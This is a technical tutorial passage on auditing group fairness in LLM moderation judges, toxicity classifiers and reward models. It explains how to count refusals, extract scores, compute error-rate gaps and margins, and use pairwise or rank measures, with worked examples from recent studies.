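Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so auditors can still compute group measures for Perspective and use them as a fixed comparison, but they advise against treating the scores as a standard for new systems. Detoxify, the leading open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's contests and carries a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. Newer safety models such as Llama Guard use a definition of harmful content given in a prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues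 ask anyone who uses an LLM judge for toxicity to publish the prompt and settings.

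## Auditing a language model that labels text as hateful or safe

When an LLM judge answers only "hateful" or "safe", an auditor can compute the same error rates as for a toxicity classifier, but the preparation is different. Before counting errors, the auditor should settle the prompt, decide how to treat refusals, and find a way to extract a score, because each of these choices can create or hide a gap between groups.

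### Policy, prompt and labels

The auditor first chooses a fixed prompt, including any definition of hate speech, and records it with the model version, the date and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) includes its full prompt, which asks for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a brief reason, in a format a program can read. Wang and Song ran the prompt at temperature 0 on two days in September 2026.

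Changes to the prompt can affect groups differently. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas, and Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B became better at detecting hate against their persona's own side. Few platforms would assign a political persona on purpose, but an auditor who rewords the prompt partway through an audit can't tell which wording produced a gap. Any work to improve the prompt should use texts outside the test set.

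The human labels need to follow the same policy as the judge. Wang and Song tested four LLMs on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short English sentences, and all four got the same 26 wrong, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. Of those 26 sentences, 24 were abuse aimed at an individual or an unprotected target, such as "You are human garbage." Only attacks on protected groups count as hateful in HateCheck, but the prompt didn't include this rule. These 24 "errors" reflect different definitions of hate speech, so an auditor should recheck the label when several models make the same mistake.

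Labels can also be wrong. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, then had two coders reread about 2,000 of the services' mistakes. The coders thought that roughly a tenth of the hate speech that the services had supposedly missed was not hateful.

### Counting refusals

An LLM may refuse to label an offensive text, answer "unknown", or return output that a program can't parse. Here are invented results for 100 acceptable texts about each of two groups.

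| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 7 |
| Judge passes | 85 | 63 |
| No usable answer | 5 | 30 |
| False positive rate if the auditor drops unanswered texts | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| False positive rate if unanswered texts count as flagged | 15% | 37% |
| False positive rate if unanswered texts count as passed | 10% | 7% |

The same answers can show almost no gap between groups, a large gap against group b or a small one in its favour, depending on how the audit counts posts the judge doesn't answer. The right way to count them depends on what the platform does with those posts. If it holds a post back, the author is no better off than if the judge had flagged it. If it publishes the post, a refusal on a hateful one is a miss. I would report the share of unanswered posts for each group and true label, then compute error rates under the platform's actual rule.

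Dropping unanswered texts can bias an audit because they are rarely a random sample. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine LLMs to rewrite hateful posts politely. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. Posts targeting nationality or religion were overrepresented among the refusals, with shares 1.63 and 1.49 times their shares of all posts. The ratio for gender and sex was 0.81. These figures may not carry over to labelling, which is a different task, but both tasks involve the same kind of post.

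Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had LLMs guess the race of American voters from their names, and separate three quantities:

total accuracy = coverage × conditional accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases that get a usable label, and conditional accuracy is the share of those labels that are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest conditional accuracy in the comparison, 89.3%, but it labelled only 50.5% of voters, so its total accuracy was 45.1%. An older program that labels everyone was right 78.5% of the time overall and 90.0% of the time on the voters Haiku labelled, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping hard names. Older Black voters were disproportionately likely to go unlabelled, which distorted the estimated age gap between Black and white voters. Every prompt variant that lowered the refusal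 rate also lowered conditional accuracy.

Researchers who audit chatbots' answers for bias often delete refusals before scoring, but finding the refusals takes some care. In one of the two datasets in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, by Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their first filter searched for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe. It missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts that used a curly apostrophe, and counting these as ordinary answers cut the ratio to 1.15. Some answers open with a disclaimer and then do the task, and Kashif and colleagues recommend recording these as a third category.

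*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a second LLM to detect refusals and found that it worked better than keywords. But a keyword filter did well in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). To test it, annotators read 504 responses, half of which the filter had classed as refusals, without seeing the study's other measurements. All the responses the filter had classed as refusals were refusals, and it caught 98.5% of the refusals in the sample.

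An even split like this gives the annotators enough refusals to study, but it can make the filter look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 4 of the 252 responses it passed were really refusals. In the sample, the filter has caught 252 of 256 refusals, or 98%. If passed responses outnumber caught ones by 20 to 1 in the full data, the filter would miss about 80 refusals for every 252 it catches, and so find only 76% of them. The auditor should weight the sample to match the full data before reporting a figure.

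### Getting a score from an LLM

Error rates need only labels. To compute an AUC, or to see what a stricter threshold would do, the auditor needs a score.

The best source is usually the model's token probabilities. An LLM writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. If p_h is the probability of "hateful" and p_s that of "safe", the score is

s = p_h / (p_h + p_s)

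Companies that reveal these probabilities usually give their logarithms. Log probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 correspond to probabilities of 0.61 and 0.30, so the score is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.30) = 0.67. If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the reasoning tends to determine the label, so most scores will be close to 0 or 1.

Some companies reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, could see only the top 20 from GPT-4o, so they gave any missing label a log probability of −50. Texts for which "hateful" is missing then score almost zero and are nearly tied at the bottom of the ranking, which lowers the AUC if some of them are hateful. Xian and colleagues also advise fitting the raw scores to human labels with logistic regression, because the raw probabilities may not suit the task. Applying the same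 increasing curve to every text doesn't change their order or the AUC, but it can move texts across a threshold. Fitting a separate curve for each group can change measures such as BPSN AUC, which compare scores between groups.

When token probabilities are unavailable, the auditor can ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero and use the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Ten queries cost ten times as much as one and give only 11 possible scores. For a text that the model calls hateful half the time, the score has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Repeating the question at temperature 0 doesn't help, because the answers barely change. When Pipal and colleagues reran 200 names, Haiku returned the same label every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99.5% of them, which shows that the labels are repeatable but not that they are correct.

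The easiest way to get a hatefulness score is to ask the model how confident it is in its label. An answer of "safe" with confidence 0.95 becomes a score of 0.05. Wang and Song checked whether their models stated higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong. The AUC was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash but only 0.778 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its mistakes.

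This invented example applies each method to the same two hateful and two harmless texts.

| Source of the score | Hateful texts | Harmless texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.55, 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Share of five answers | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.875 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.625 |
| Label only | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75 |

Token probabilities rank all four pairs correctly. Sampling ties one pair, which counts as half, because 0.62 and 0.55 both give three answers in five. Stated confidence does worse than the bare label here because the model states its highest confidence for the text it mislabels. An AUC therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the judge, so comparing an AUC from token probabilities with one from stated confidence doesn't isolate the difference between models.

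A model's stated score may not match its own label. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) asked LLMs for both a score and a yes-or-no answer on the same sentences, then estimated the score at which each model's answer switched to "hateful". For Mistral Large, that score was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and about 0.5 for sentences about Asians. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the scores would therefore give different error rates than using the labels, and the difference would vary by group. The audit should use the labels if the platform acts on them.

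Scores also allow a simple check without a threshold. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) compares groups by their average scores for safe and for unsafe texts instead of by the two error rates. This is the comparison used in Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. Unlike the AUC, these averages depend on the scale of the scores, so they can be compared only when every text was scored in the same way.

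### Error rates and their margins

With the answers in hand, the auditor computes the false positive and false negative rates for each group. A common summary is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate, which Xian and colleagues use as their measure of how far a system departs from equalized odds:

V = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a′)|, over all groups a and a′ and both values of y

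Random variation inflates the largest gap between groups, because taking the maximum favors gaps that chance has widened. Eight groups make 28 pairs, so two error rates give 56 gaps. Even if the judge's true error rates were the same for every group, about three of the 56 gaps would fall outside their 95% margins by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the most important comparisons in advance and publish all the rates.

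For two groups of unrelated texts, the 95% margin on a gap between rates p_a and p_b is approximately

±1.96 × √[p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b]

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of texts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 12% of 400 acceptable texts about group a and 8% of 400 about group b. The gap is 4 points and the margin is 4.1, so the interval just includes zero. With 1,000 texts per group the margin falls to 2.6 points and the gap is clear.

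The formula doesn't apply when texts share their wording. If seven versions of one sentence each name a different group, the model is likely to label all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly. Wang and Song get their intervals by resampling, as Surana did, but they draw whole templates, so all seven versions stay together.

### What recent audits found

The two 2025 audits of commercial moderation services reach opposite conclusions about Google's service, mainly because they use different measures. Some of these services run on LLMs, but their customers can't write the moderation policy.

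Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai on Jigsaw's comments and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They measured demographic parity and a version of it that compares groups only among comments that another model judged to have a similar attitude to the group. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps, particularly for sexual orientation. Google's looked almost perfectly fair, but so did their baseline, which labels comments safe or unsafe at random.

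Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five services, including Google's, and compared error rates on four datasets. On 50,000 news comments, Google's service missed only 1.8% of the hateful ones but wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. In another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. When a service flags most comments about every group, its flag rates can't differ much between groups, which is why Google's looked so good on demographic parity. Across the services, they found excessive flagging of harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, while the services missed much of the hate against disabled people.

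Achara and Chhabra also tested whether the services gave the same answer after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased a comment. Of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service first labeled unsafe, it labeled only 35% unsafe after paraphrasing. The researchers read 100 paraphrased versions of harmful Reddit comments and found that only 16 had become harmless. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made some services fairer and others less fair, so a parity result at one threshold is weak evidence about parity at another.

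Scores also depend on the choice of system. Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 groups with the same phrases and scored them with seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Perspective. The average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Part of this disagreement is only a difference in scale. OpenAI's service flags text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63, so a score of 0.6 would lead to a flag from OpenAI's service but not from Mistral's.

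The results for positive sentences are harder to dismiss. Mistral's service scored positive statements about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes also found that hate against groups defined by education or interests scored lower than hate against races. That gap may be correct, because many hate speech policies don't cover education or interests. Their results for Mistral Large are less certain, because it often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

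Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an insult or a friendly greeting. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers tested four general LLMs and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison, and measured agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa:

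κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often but have a kappa of 0. Kappa for the systems ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, the best result was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed post.

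These figures probably exaggerate the failure. The systems give different kinds of output, and Chance and Chang had to map each one to "reclaimed" or "derogatory". WildGuard was built to check requests to a chatbot, and they counted its "harmful request" flag as "derogatory". They also told the annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the LLMs did not include this instruction.

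A second prompt gave the models this information and defined reclaimed and derogatory uses. It brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but moved Llama 3 further away. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, the researchers instead added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change protected some reclaimed speech but also let more abuse through.

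### Why raw gaps mislead

Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing error rates between groups assumes that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. The second assumption is often false. In their own audit, error rates depended heavily on the material. Amazon's service, one of the best in the audit, wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless news comments but 44.2% of the harmless posts in a collection of short social media texts.

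Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of plain mentions of a group and 40% of posts that quote or reclaim a slur, whichever group the text is about. If 10% of the acceptable texts about group a and 50% of those about group b contain a slur, the false positive rates will be 8.5% for group a and 22.5% for group b. The judge's error rate on each kind of text is the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the difference in how many acceptable texts contain a slur.

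HateCheck lets auditors hold the wording fixed while changing the group named. It has 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song ran all of these sentences through DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four models did very well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless texts passed) above 0.95 on the full suite.

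Their question was whether the models also have measurement invariance, meaning that an instrument applies the same concept in the same way to every group. Equalized odds is a weaker requirement, since it compares all hateful texts about one group with all hateful texts about another, whatever those texts happen to say. To test invariance, Wang and Song calculate each group's excess error:

Δ_g = average over templates t of [e_tg − (average of e_th over the six other groups h)]

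Here e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels the version of template t about group g, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four hateful templates. In the first, the model misses only the sentence about women, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. In the second, it misses the sentences about women and two of the six other groups, which gives 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. In the third, it misses only the sentence about Muslims, which gives 0 − 1/6 = −0.17. In the fourth, it catches all the hateful sentences, which gives 0. The average is 0.375, so women have an excess false negative rate of 37.5 percentage points.

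The real figures were much smaller, but two of those for women were clearly above zero. The table gives excess false negative rates in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

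A researcher who used Hy4 to measure how much online hate targets each group would underestimate hate against women, and the model's balanced accuracy of 0.959 would not reveal the error. HateCheck reported a similar gap in smaller classifiers in 2021. But MiniMax had almost no gap, so the problem isn't inevitable. All four models come from Chinese companies, and the test used short, artificial sentences in English, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold for other models or for real posts.

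False positives showed the opposite pattern. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the wording was identical, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points (0.2 to 7.8). Most of the raw gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. They accounted for 8 of the 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people. These estimates are rough because there are only 96 harmless templates, so a single sentence changes a group's rate by about one percentage point.

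An auditor should report both the raw gap and the excess error. The raw rate shows how often the judge flags acceptable texts about a group, and the excess error shows how much of the difference comes from naming the group. Even if GLM gave the same label to sentences that differ only in the group named, a platform using it would still delete harmless posts by Black users who reclaim a slur.

### Reading the judge's reasons

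The models gave a reason for each label, so Wang and Song could compare the reasons given for the same sentence when it named different groups. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless and described it as personal dislike of a specific individual. When "trans people" replaced "women", Hy4 called the sentence hate speech against a group.

To count such cases, they looked for templates where the reason given for the missed sentence described it as personal or not aimed at a group, while the reason given for another version, correctly labelled, mentioned a protected group. They found this in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the sentence about women, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek.

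The count could exaggerate the contrast because the program that coded the reasons searched for set phrases, including "toward a woman" but apparently no equivalent for the other groups. The stated reason also may not be what led to the decision, since the model gives it after the label and has to justify a harmless label somehow.

Some misses may also come from the wording of the test sentences. DeepSeek and GLM both labeled "I really am just going to murder that woman" safe, treating it as a threat against one person. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the identity, so the two versions may not mean quite the same thing, although HateCheck labels both hateful. Wording can't explain every miss, since Hy4 also labeled "Women are just so sickening" safe.

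To test whether telling the model what counts as hate speech would help, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, and reran all 2,947 sentences. Hy4's excess false negative rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and DeepSeek's fell from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, though the intervals are wide enough that the definition may have helped somewhat. It didn't close the gap, and in 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses, the reason given still described the attack as personal.

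With the definition in the prompt, Hy4's excess false negative rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a significant increase. The definition mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 labeled 13 sentences safe that it had previously labeled hateful, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups". HateCheck labels those sentences hateful, so the audit counts them as 13 new errors, even though Hy4's new labels arguably follow the policy in the prompt.

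## Where group measures fail for scores, preferences and written verdicts

Error rates suit a judge that returns labels, but scores, choices between two answers, and written comments each violate at least one assumption behind the group measures.

| Assumption | Example where it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is the positive class | A choice between two answers | Count agreement with human choices |
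| Each item belongs to one group | A comparison of two people's essays | Report a rate for each ordered pair of groups |
| A threshold turns scores into decisions | Marks from 1 to 5 | Compare scores in pairs |
| Scores share a scale across prompts | Rewards | Compare within a prompt, or train on absolute ratings |
| The groups' items are comparable | Groups that ask different questions | Partial: compare accuracy within each group |
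| The output is a label or a number | Written feedback | Partial: label features of the text |

### Choices between two answers

When a judge picks answer B over answer A, neither choice is the "positive" one, so there are no false positives to count. An auditor can still measure how often the judge picks the answer that people picked. This gives one rate instead of two, because the type of error depends on which answer we call positive. If people picked A, the judge's choice of B is a false negative when we call A positive and a false positive when we call B positive.

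In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) penalize a reward model during training when the average probability it gives to the answer people preferred differs between groups. They tested three small models on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Gemma 2's bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. They compared the result with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without the penalty, so the training data may explain some of the gain.

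The familiar names of fairness measures can mislead here. Choi and colleagues call their requirement demographic parity, but it relies on human preferences, whereas ordinary demographic parity needs no labels. Their version of equalized odds sorts pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly, not by a human label. An auditor should check the formula before relying on either term.

A comparison can also involve two groups at once. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, handle this with a separate accuracy for each ordered pair of groups:

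A(a > b) = P(f(x) > f(x′) | y > y′, x from group a, x′ from group b)

Here f is the judge's score and y the human rating, so A(a > b) is the judge's accuracy when the better text comes from group a and the worse one from group b. Suppose a judge compares essays by native speakers with essays by second-language students. In 100 pairs, human markers prefer the native speaker's essay, and the judge agrees in 90. In another 100 they prefer the student's essay, and the judge agrees in 70. Its overall accuracy of 80% hides a clear lean toward native speakers. Pairwise equal opportunity requires the two rates to be the same. (One measure of self-preference works similarly, with the judge's own answers as one of the groups.)

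With eight groups, there are 64 of these rates, many based on few pairs, so Narasimhan and colleagues also suggest averaging each group's rates over all the groups it is compared with.

The number of groups grows quickly when one person belongs to several. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four marital statuses make 40 combinations and 780 pairs of combinations. Choi and colleagues compare every combination with a single reference group, which takes 39 comparisons. If every combination is within 5 points of the reference, no two combinations can differ by more than 10 points. Making fewer comparisons reduces computation, but 1,000 texts would still leave an average of 25 per combination.

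### Scores without a threshold

A teacher who receives a mark of 3 out of 5 may simply pass it on to the student. Without a pass mark there are no decisions, and so no error rates. Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, propose a form of demographic parity for such ratings. If we draw one text at random from each of two groups, each text should be equally likely to have the higher score. The departure from parity is a statistic known as the rank-biserial correlation:

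RB = f − u

In the difference f − u, f is the share of cross-group pairs in which group a's text scores higher, and u is the share in which group b's text does. Ties count toward neither. A difference of 0 means parity, and 1 means that every text from group a outscores every text from group b. When there are no ties, Jigsaw's Average Equality Gaps are half this difference, computed among comments with the same true label.

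The rank-biserial correlation can reveal a problem that average scores hide. Suppose an LLM scores eight job applicants.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Group b | 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.75 |

The groups' average scores are equal, but group a's applicant scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so RB = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If an employer interviews only the top two applicants, neither will be from group b.

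In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested how well such measures predict gaps in selection rates between groups. Ten LLMs scored résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and essays by native English speakers and students from ten Asian countries and territories. They then simulated many rounds of selecting the highest-scoring candidates and correlated each measure with the resulting gaps.

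| Measure | Résumés | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The gap in average scores worked well for essays but was almost useless for résumés, where the more biased models tended to have smaller gaps. This is probably because the résumé scores were heavily skewed, with a few very low scores that pulled the averages down without affecting who came top, as in the example above.

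Part of the success of the rank-biserial correlation (RB) follows from its definition, f − u. If an employer chooses between two applicants, one from each group, the gap in selection rates equals f − u. With larger pools, the gap can differ from RB. For example, if four essays from group a all get 3 and four from group b get 1, 1, 5 and 5, the averages are equal and RB is 0, but group b has all the top marks and all the failures.

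A measure of the whole distribution would show this difference. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) describes one, the area between the two groups' cumulative curves. Each curve plots the share of a group at or below each score. In the essay example the area is 2 points, because every mark of 3 would have to change by two points to turn one set of marks into the other. For single scores this area equals the "earth mover's distance", which Cyberey and colleagues also tested. It did not correlate with the selection gaps for résumés, because it includes all differences in scores, even those among applicants who had no chance of selection. If the auditor knows the number of places or the cutoff, it is better to compute the selection rates directly.

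Ties can also hide a judge's preferences. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. At that rate, f and u add up to 0.33, so RB can't exceed that however strongly the judge favours a group. In another test on 7,000 pairs, the judge tied 60% when it scored the responses separately but only 4% when it compared them directly. An audit of a judge's scores may therefore miss preferences that appear when a company uses the same model to compare responses.

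### Demographic parity for reward models

Comparing average rewards is still an obvious way to check a reward model, and Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this for eight reward models in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They wanted an alternative to identity swaps, which assume that people from different groups ask the same questions and say who they are. Song and colleagues argue that, in practice, people's questions come from their own interests and experiences, and people seldom state their identity. A model that ignored every mention of identity would pass a swap test even if it did badly on the questions that one group tends to ask.

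Their definition lets the prompts differ. Let X_a be the prompts typical of group a and M(x) the reward for the response to prompt x. If the responses are equally good, fairness requires for every two groups

|average of M(x) over X_a − average of M(x) over X_b| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

Song and colleagues knew of no public data from companies such as OpenAI that linked users' prompts to their demographics, so they used papers from arXiv, where researchers post their work. They treated eight disciplines as social groups: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. For each discipline they took 2,000 papers listed under no other category. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. They reasoned that experts had written all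 the abstracts, so a fair reward model should give each discipline the same average score.

None of the eight models did. The test was an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between the disciplines' averages with the variation within each discipline. Its F statistic is about 1 when the groups don't differ, and here it ranged from 70 to 518. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly.

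With 16,000 abstracts, though, even small differences are significant. The F statistic also gives the share of the variation in rewards that lies between disciplines:

share = 7F / (7F + 15,992)

Here 7 is the number of groups minus one, and 15,992 is the number of abstracts minus the number of groups. The share is 3% for the lowest F and 18% for the highest, so most of the variation was between abstracts in the same discipline.

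Because the models use different scales, Song and colleagues also computed a normalised gap, which is the highest group average minus the lowest, divided by the mean across groups. The ranks in the table come from RewardBench, a leaderboard that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench rank | F | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1 | 428 | 12.49% |
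| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2 | 70 | 9.78% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 8 | 135 | 82.09% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 12 | 233 | −111.52% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 156 | 39.53% |
| tulu-v2.5-13b | 19 | 385 | 262.89% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 270 | 110.63% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 518 | 87.46% |

The two highest-ranked models have the smallest gaps, and Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairer ones. But Nemotron has the second-highest F statistic, which suggests the opposite. The negative gap for FsfairX is also a warning, because the highest average minus the lowest can't be negative. The model's mean reward must therefore be below zero.

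### Offsets that change no preference

The normalised gap depends on where zero falls on a model's reward scale, which preference training doesn't fix. Suppose two groups have average rewards of 1 and 2. The gap is their difference divided by their mean, 1/1.5, or 67%. Adding 10 to every reward makes it 1/11.5, or 8.7%, and subtracting 2 from the original rewards makes it −200%. All three versions of the model rank responses the same way, so the conclusion that better models are fairer may reflect only how far their average rewards are from zero.

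Dividing by the spread of the rewards instead of their mean would solve that problem, but the group averages themselves are also open to doubt. Most reward models learn from the preference formula introduced earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x with a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₀, training minimizes

loss = −log P(y₁ over y₀)

P depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, training recovers the true reward only up to an added constant. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise*. If we add c(x) to every reward for prompt x, then

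[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₀) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

and the loss stays the same. In this invented example, the second model adds 2 to every reward for the economics prompt.

| | Physics: real abstract | Physics: weak abstract | Economics: real abstract | Economics: weak abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second model | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Both models prefer each real abstract with 88% probability, and nothing in training favours one model over the other. But the first satisfies Song and colleagues' definition perfectly, while the second has a normalised gap of 50%.

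Offsets of this kind seem to be large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the rewards, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. The Bradley–Terry argument doesn't apply directly to prompted LLM judges, but the shares for two of them were similar, at 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

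The argument doesn't apply to every reward model, either. ArmoRM learned from ratings of individual responses, which does penalize rewards at the wrong level. The argument also doesn't prove that the gaps Song and colleagues reported are arbitrary. The discipline averages of five other models correlated above 0.8 with Nemotron's, which would be unlikely if the offsets were unrelated. The models may have learned a common pattern from similar training data, as Song and colleagues suggest, or the abstracts may really differ in how well they answer the prompts.

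### When the level of a reward matters

Song and colleagues worry that unfair rewards will make the final language model unfair. An offset c(x) shouldn't do this in the usual training method, because it adds the same amount to the reward for every response to x, so the best model stays the same. For the same reason, an offset doesn't change which of several responses to one prompt is chosen as the best.

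Developers often filter by a cutoff instead, scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping those that pass for training. With a cutoff of 4, filtering with the second model in the table above would keep the real economics abstract and discard the equally good physics abstract. Physicists' questions would then be scarcer in the training data. Because a cutoff is a threshold, the auditor can compute ordinary demographic parity by comparing the share of each group's responses that pass.

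The auditor should do this on the data the developer will actually filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cutoffs that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2, a later dataset.

Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes the offsets, but it can make selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this on HelpSteer, using averages from separately generated responses, and then kept the top 30%. The responses they kept were less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People had rated responses to some prompts higher than responses to others, and the subtraction discarded what the models had learned about these differences. It would also hide real bias against one group's questions from an audit.

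Training on absolute ratings is more promising. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average human rating as a target. With the target, the larger model selected responses rated 0.12 points higher. The version without it was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, 76.1% against 75.3%, so a leaderboard like RewardBench would have ranked that version higher even though it selected lower-rated responses. *WildReward* (2026) takes a related approach, using signs of satisfaction in real conversations to train a reward model to place responses to all prompts on one scale. Neither method guarantees equal treatment of groups, because the ratings may favour one group.

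### Comparable items

Even on a perfect common scale, a difference in averages is evidence of bias only if the groups' responses are equally good. Song and colleagues assume this because experts wrote the abstracts, but they report no human ratings to check it. An expert's abstract isn't necessarily a good answer to the prompt. Titles vary in how much they reveal about a paper's content, so abstracts may fit their prompts better in one field than in another. Typical length and the amount of notation also vary between fields. A judge that scores long answers higher could therefore give economists and physicists different averages even if the field itself had no effect on its scores.

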